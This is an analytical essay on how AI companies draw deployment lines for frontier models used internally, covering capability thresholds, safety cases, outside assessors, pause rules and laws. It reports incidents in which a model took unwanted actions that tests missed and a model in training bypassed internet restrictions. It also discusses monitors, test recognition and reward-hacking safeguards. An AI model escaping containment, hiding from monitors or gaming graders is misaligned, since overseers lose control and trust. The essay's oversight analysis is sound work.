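Tight permissions and good monitors only help if the company has decided where to apply them. A company's deployment line separates the uses it allows from those that need more safeguards or must stop. The company can draw this line around a whole field of work, around particular tasks and permissions, at a level of model capability, or at a standard of evidence that staff must meet before using a model. In practice, companies combine these.

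### Lines around a field or a task

A limit on a field of research is the easiest kind to state. OpenAI has set one on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Such a limit needs no benchmark and doesn't have to change with every new model.

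But a company can get very close to fully autonomous research without crossing such a line. If people choose the research goals and approve each large training run while agents do everything in between, the process isn't fully autonomous, even if the people understand little of it. OpenAI says any decision to go further must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A limit on all use of AI in AI research would catch the dangerous work earlier, but it would also block low-risk uses such as literature searches.

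Lines around tasks and permissions are more precise than lines around whole fields. For example, an agent might be allowed to propose a code change but not approve it, or to start a small training run but not a large one. Engineers can enforce these limits in software, and they reflect what makes a use safety-critical more closely than a field's name does. OpenAI's current rule that frontier models train without live internet access is one such limit, and it applies to every frontier model, whether or not anyone suspects the model is dangerous.

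Reviewing permissions one at a time misses the risks that come from combining them. Kwon and Casper point out that when an AI system can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the whole risk. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them and 1,140 sets of three, so nobody will review every combination. A company also has to update its list of permissions whenever it adds a tool, and staff in a hurry will ask for exceptions.

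### Lines at a level of capability

A capability threshold commits a company to stronger safeguards once its models gain a specified capability. This makes sense because the same permission is more dangerous when a more capable model has it. The company can also prepare the safeguards in advance if it can tell when its models are getting close to the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For AI that improves AI, a model reaches High in the 2025 version when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, indicated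 by either an agent that outperforms the best human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

These levels may change soon or may have changed already. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

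The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had two levels for AI research. A model would reach one if it made AI progress substantially faster than it had historically been, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. According to her summary, Anthropic will have reached the threshold when two conditions hold:

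- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop. If Anthropic were late to recognize that it had reached the threshold, it would already be in the period these safeguards were meant for, possibly without having finished them.

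Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high. Anthropic acknowledged in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

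Even with METR's measurements, it is hard to tell who is right. METR's best estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but its range of 1.3 to 3 extends to both sides of the line. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the rate before then, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI had already made research 10% faster by October 2025, the total speed-up would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. If the fastest earlier period was instead 10% faster than the rate METR used, the speed-up would be 1.9/1.1, or about 1.7.

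The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI must cause the entire doubling, Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold, but it could reasonably be said to have reached it if AI only has to be the main cause.

Tests of individual models are less useful than they used to be. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder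 to measure.

Benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real research is messier. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark data predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published similar details. If the same is true there, a doubling in benchmark progress may mean much less than a doubling in useful research.

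Naam's criticism is a good reason to use real work as well as benchmarks when setting a threshold, but a less convincing reason to wait. Results from real work come later than benchmark scores, so a company that relied on them alone would probably learn that it had crossed the threshold some months after it did.

### A shared limit on capability

In late November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, the limits would be part of shared safety standards and could rise as safety techniques improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit.

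Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. Better alignment wouldn't remove this risk, so the risk is a separate reason for a capability limit. They would focus the first limit on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text comes in small pieces called tokens, and the formula is

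perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The measure is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve and doesn't saturate as easily as a set of exam questions. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(1000/800), or about 13.5. Companies could make the values easier to compare by measuring per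 character and agreeing on a secret text that no model has trained on.

Pachocki also raises a more serious caveat, which is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at research while its score stayed the same. OpenAI published its models' scores over time as a start, but they come from its own internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. No one could apply it as a limit yet, so for now it is better understood as a starting point for negotiation.

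### Evidence before use

A company can ask whether someone has shown that a particular use is safe enough, instead of asking how capable the model is. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that older safety-critical industries have used arguments of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and noted that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

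A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run won't cause severe harm outside the company". The writers break that claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. They might claim that the list of network connections is complete, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could stop the run in time. Reviewers then look for claims with weak evidence and for claims that would fail for the same reason.

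The structure of a case matters because confidence falls as the main claim depends on more smaller claims. If it needs ten to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A case is much stronger if any one of three independent safeguards would be enough than if all three must work.

The best argument for an evidence rule is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the model. When tests become uninformative, a model may not trigger a capability threshold, but under an evidence rule the work can't start until someone finds better evidence. The weakness is that the company usually writes the case for using the model, judges it and benefits from the result.

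In late September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

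The guidelines cover how a company trains the model, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The Indian Express describes several of the measures:

- Agents and people check the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks.
- The company tracks how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and sets levels that would block further work.
- Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides problems from monitors.
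- Teams attack the containment using versions of the model from the same training run.
- Nobody can alter the records of what agents did.
- A live monitor can alert someone on call and automatically pause the affected run.

The six safeguards on this list are useful, but a company could carry out all of them and still not know how likely a severe failure is. The requirement on test recognition is perhaps the most valuable, because most of the other evidence is less reliable if a model detects that it is being tested.

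In November, OpenAI described a wider system with three stages: research, where models work in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. It also tests monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, cheating is easier to detect when the model writes down its plan to cheat.

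Reviewing models before internal deployment is an improvement, because a company that only reviews them before release can use an unreviewed model on its own code for months. But OpenAI still makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, may review the findings, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the Preparedness Framework, company leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

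Anthropic publishes its evidence at intervals. Its 14 August report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web, and METR's review of the section on automated research came out 113 days after that cut-off. By then, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, which The Indian Express lists as Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Anthropic may run its own checks before its staff start using a model, but outsiders did not have both a full argument and an independent review of it until METR's review came out. METR's separate assessment of the pace of research did include the newer models.

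### Outside assessors

Outside reviewers can make a company's judgement of its own evidence more credible, depending on what they can see and publish. The terms of METR's reviews at Anthropic have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the November review, METR saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings.

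Anthropic has since promised six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That access still depends on company policy, and an assessor that needs to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict, even if its staff are honest.

On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

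| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
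| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see things that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo Research also negotiated some sensible protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

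Even so, the assessors have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

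thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their point. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

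These limits matter because an assessor is unlikely to find the failures that the studies of supervision describe, such as exceptions that pile up or warnings that sit in a queue, in a model's test results. Staff who work with the model every day may know about them, and some would probably mention them in Slack. The four assessments can therefore provide good evidence about OpenAI's models and tests but much weaker evidence about how the company behaves under pressure.

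### What companies have paused so far

A deployment line also needs a way to stop work that has already begun. OpenAI did this three times in 2026.

In the first pause, OpenAI withdrew the long-running model from its staff after the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI added the monitor that follows whole sessions, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. The company told the public about the pause on 20 July, several weeks after the model had returned to limited use.

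The second pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned frontier run while it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, eWeek reported. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The third pause was the widest. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Frontier training resumed on 1 October.

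| | Model withdrawn from staff | August | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | The attack on Hugging Face | A model in training reached the internet |
| What stopped | All internal use of that model | Deployment-focused training, and the largest planned run | The affected run, then all work with tools by the most capable models |
| What could continue | Work with other models | Other kinds of training | Work with less capable models, and use without tools |
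| Condition for resuming | New safeguards that did well on past cases | Stronger safeguards | Confidence in additional safeguards |

Of the three pauses, the withdrawal limited what one model could do inside the company, the August pause limited the creation of better models, and the September pause did both. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra from release in the autumn, but delaying a release doesn't by itself limit internal use.

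All three pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work within days. They are weaker examples of a rule, because OpenAI set the scope after each incident and itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders found the September pause hard to follow. TechCrunch linked it to several incidents, not just the one on 20 September, and asked OpenAI to clarify whether it was still in effect, according to InfoCom's report of 1 December.

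Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. A planned delay gives safety staff time without anyone having to prove that something is wrong. But the length is somewhat arbitrary, and six weeks is useful only if the company knows what it wants to finish in that time.

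### What a usable pause rule has to state

A company that writes its rule before an incident can avoid arguing about it during one.

The rule needs a trigger that staff on duty can recognise without a debate, such as "a model in training has reached the live internet". "Monitoring has raised serious concerns" would be a poor trigger, because people will disagree about what is serious, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

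A pause rule also has to state which models and activities stop. Stopping only training would let a faulty model keep working on the company's code. If the rule names just that model, it might miss closely related ones, which learned from the same data and may have the same fault. The company should decide in advance what happens to work the model has already done, such as training data not yet used for its successor.

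Some work has to continue during a pause. If the paused model also runs the company's monitors, switching it off everywhere removes protection just when the company needs it. The rule should list a replacement for each protective job, or the conditions under which the model may keep doing it. Engineers also need to run the model in a sealed environment to find out what went wrong.

Someone has to have the authority to start a pause, and many people should have it, because a mistaken pause usually only causes a delay. Preferably, a different person has to approve ending the pause. That person shouldn't be the manager responsible for the delayed project.

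The hardest part is setting the condition for resuming. OpenAI's condition, "confidence" in new safeguards, could mean almost anything. Replaying past cases is better, but a few cases can't show much. Suppose a new monitor catches all 50 harmful actions in a replay. With 95% confidence, this shows only that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar actions (roughly 3/50), and the next failure may be of a different kind. A better rule would specify the tests beforehand, include new attacks by people who didn't build the safeguard, and begin with limited access, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

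Finally, the rule should say when the company will inform its board, regulators and the public. Immediate publication could help attackers if the flaw has not been fixed. Once the company has fixed it, there is less reason to wait, and other developers may have the same flaw.

A rule that combines these elements might read: "If a model in training reaches the internet without permission, its run stops automatically. Related models lose access to tools until a person outside the project confirms the cause. Work resumes after the fix passes an independent team's test. The board is told of the incident within a day."

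Strict rules have drawbacks. If a false alarm occurs once a month and stops all frontier work for two days, the company loses 24 days of that work a year, and staff will want to make the trigger less sensitive. They may also hesitate to report problems that could halt their colleagues' work. One solution is to stop the affected job automatically but require a person to confirm the problem before the pause extends to other work. Another is for all developers to pause at the same time. InfoCom reported that OpenAI complained its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards. That complaint is part of OpenAI's case for shared standards.

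### What the law requires for internal use

Most of these lines are voluntary. Kwon and Casper compared how several laws and proposals treated internal deployment as of January 2026. The most relevant are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

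| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensively", a key term | Yes, with the same undefined term | It seems to, if the company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular documents | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, every quarter | The same | A general safety framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
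| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any point in a model's life |
| Updates | Yearly review of the company's framework | The same | When capabilities change materially, as the company judges it |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it uses a model internally. They mainly require companies to write down how they manage risks and to report on them. New York also requires developers to register, and California protects some employees who report dangers. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be stricter about releases, but it includes no way to enforce its rules against a company that uses a system only internally.

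Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. A company that lets 50 engineers use a new model for coding may or may not be using it "extensively", and the company itself makes the first judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It applies OpenAI's risk process to external deployments and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from models circumventing oversight. That would cover an agent that hides from its monitors, but probably not an accidental flaw in training data.

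Another gap is that the laws rely on assessments at fixed times, while internal systems change continuously. Released products have versions because customers need stability, but staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or give it wider access on any day. Anthropic finished training at least two internal models between July and September, so a quarterly summary could be out of date before anyone reads it. Neither state law defines which changes require an earlier update.

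The third gap is that regulators know only what companies tell them. Users, researchers and competitors can all find problems in a released model, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. California and New York receive summaries of the risks but not the test results behind them, and neither state can independently verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular because regulators need information to know where to look, but they have to investigate to get that information.

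Requiring permission would solve some of this, because a company would have to provide evidence before it started. But an agency couldn't approve every change to a system that changes daily, and it would need staff who understand the evidence as well as the company does. It could more realistically require approval, or at least notice, at the few points where the risk rises sharply, such as when a new frontier model first gets access to the company's code or starts to work on its own successor. OpenAI's three stages already include one such point, which suggests that such a rule could work. The agency would still depend on the company to report honestly when it reaches one, unless inspectors or embedded assessors could check.
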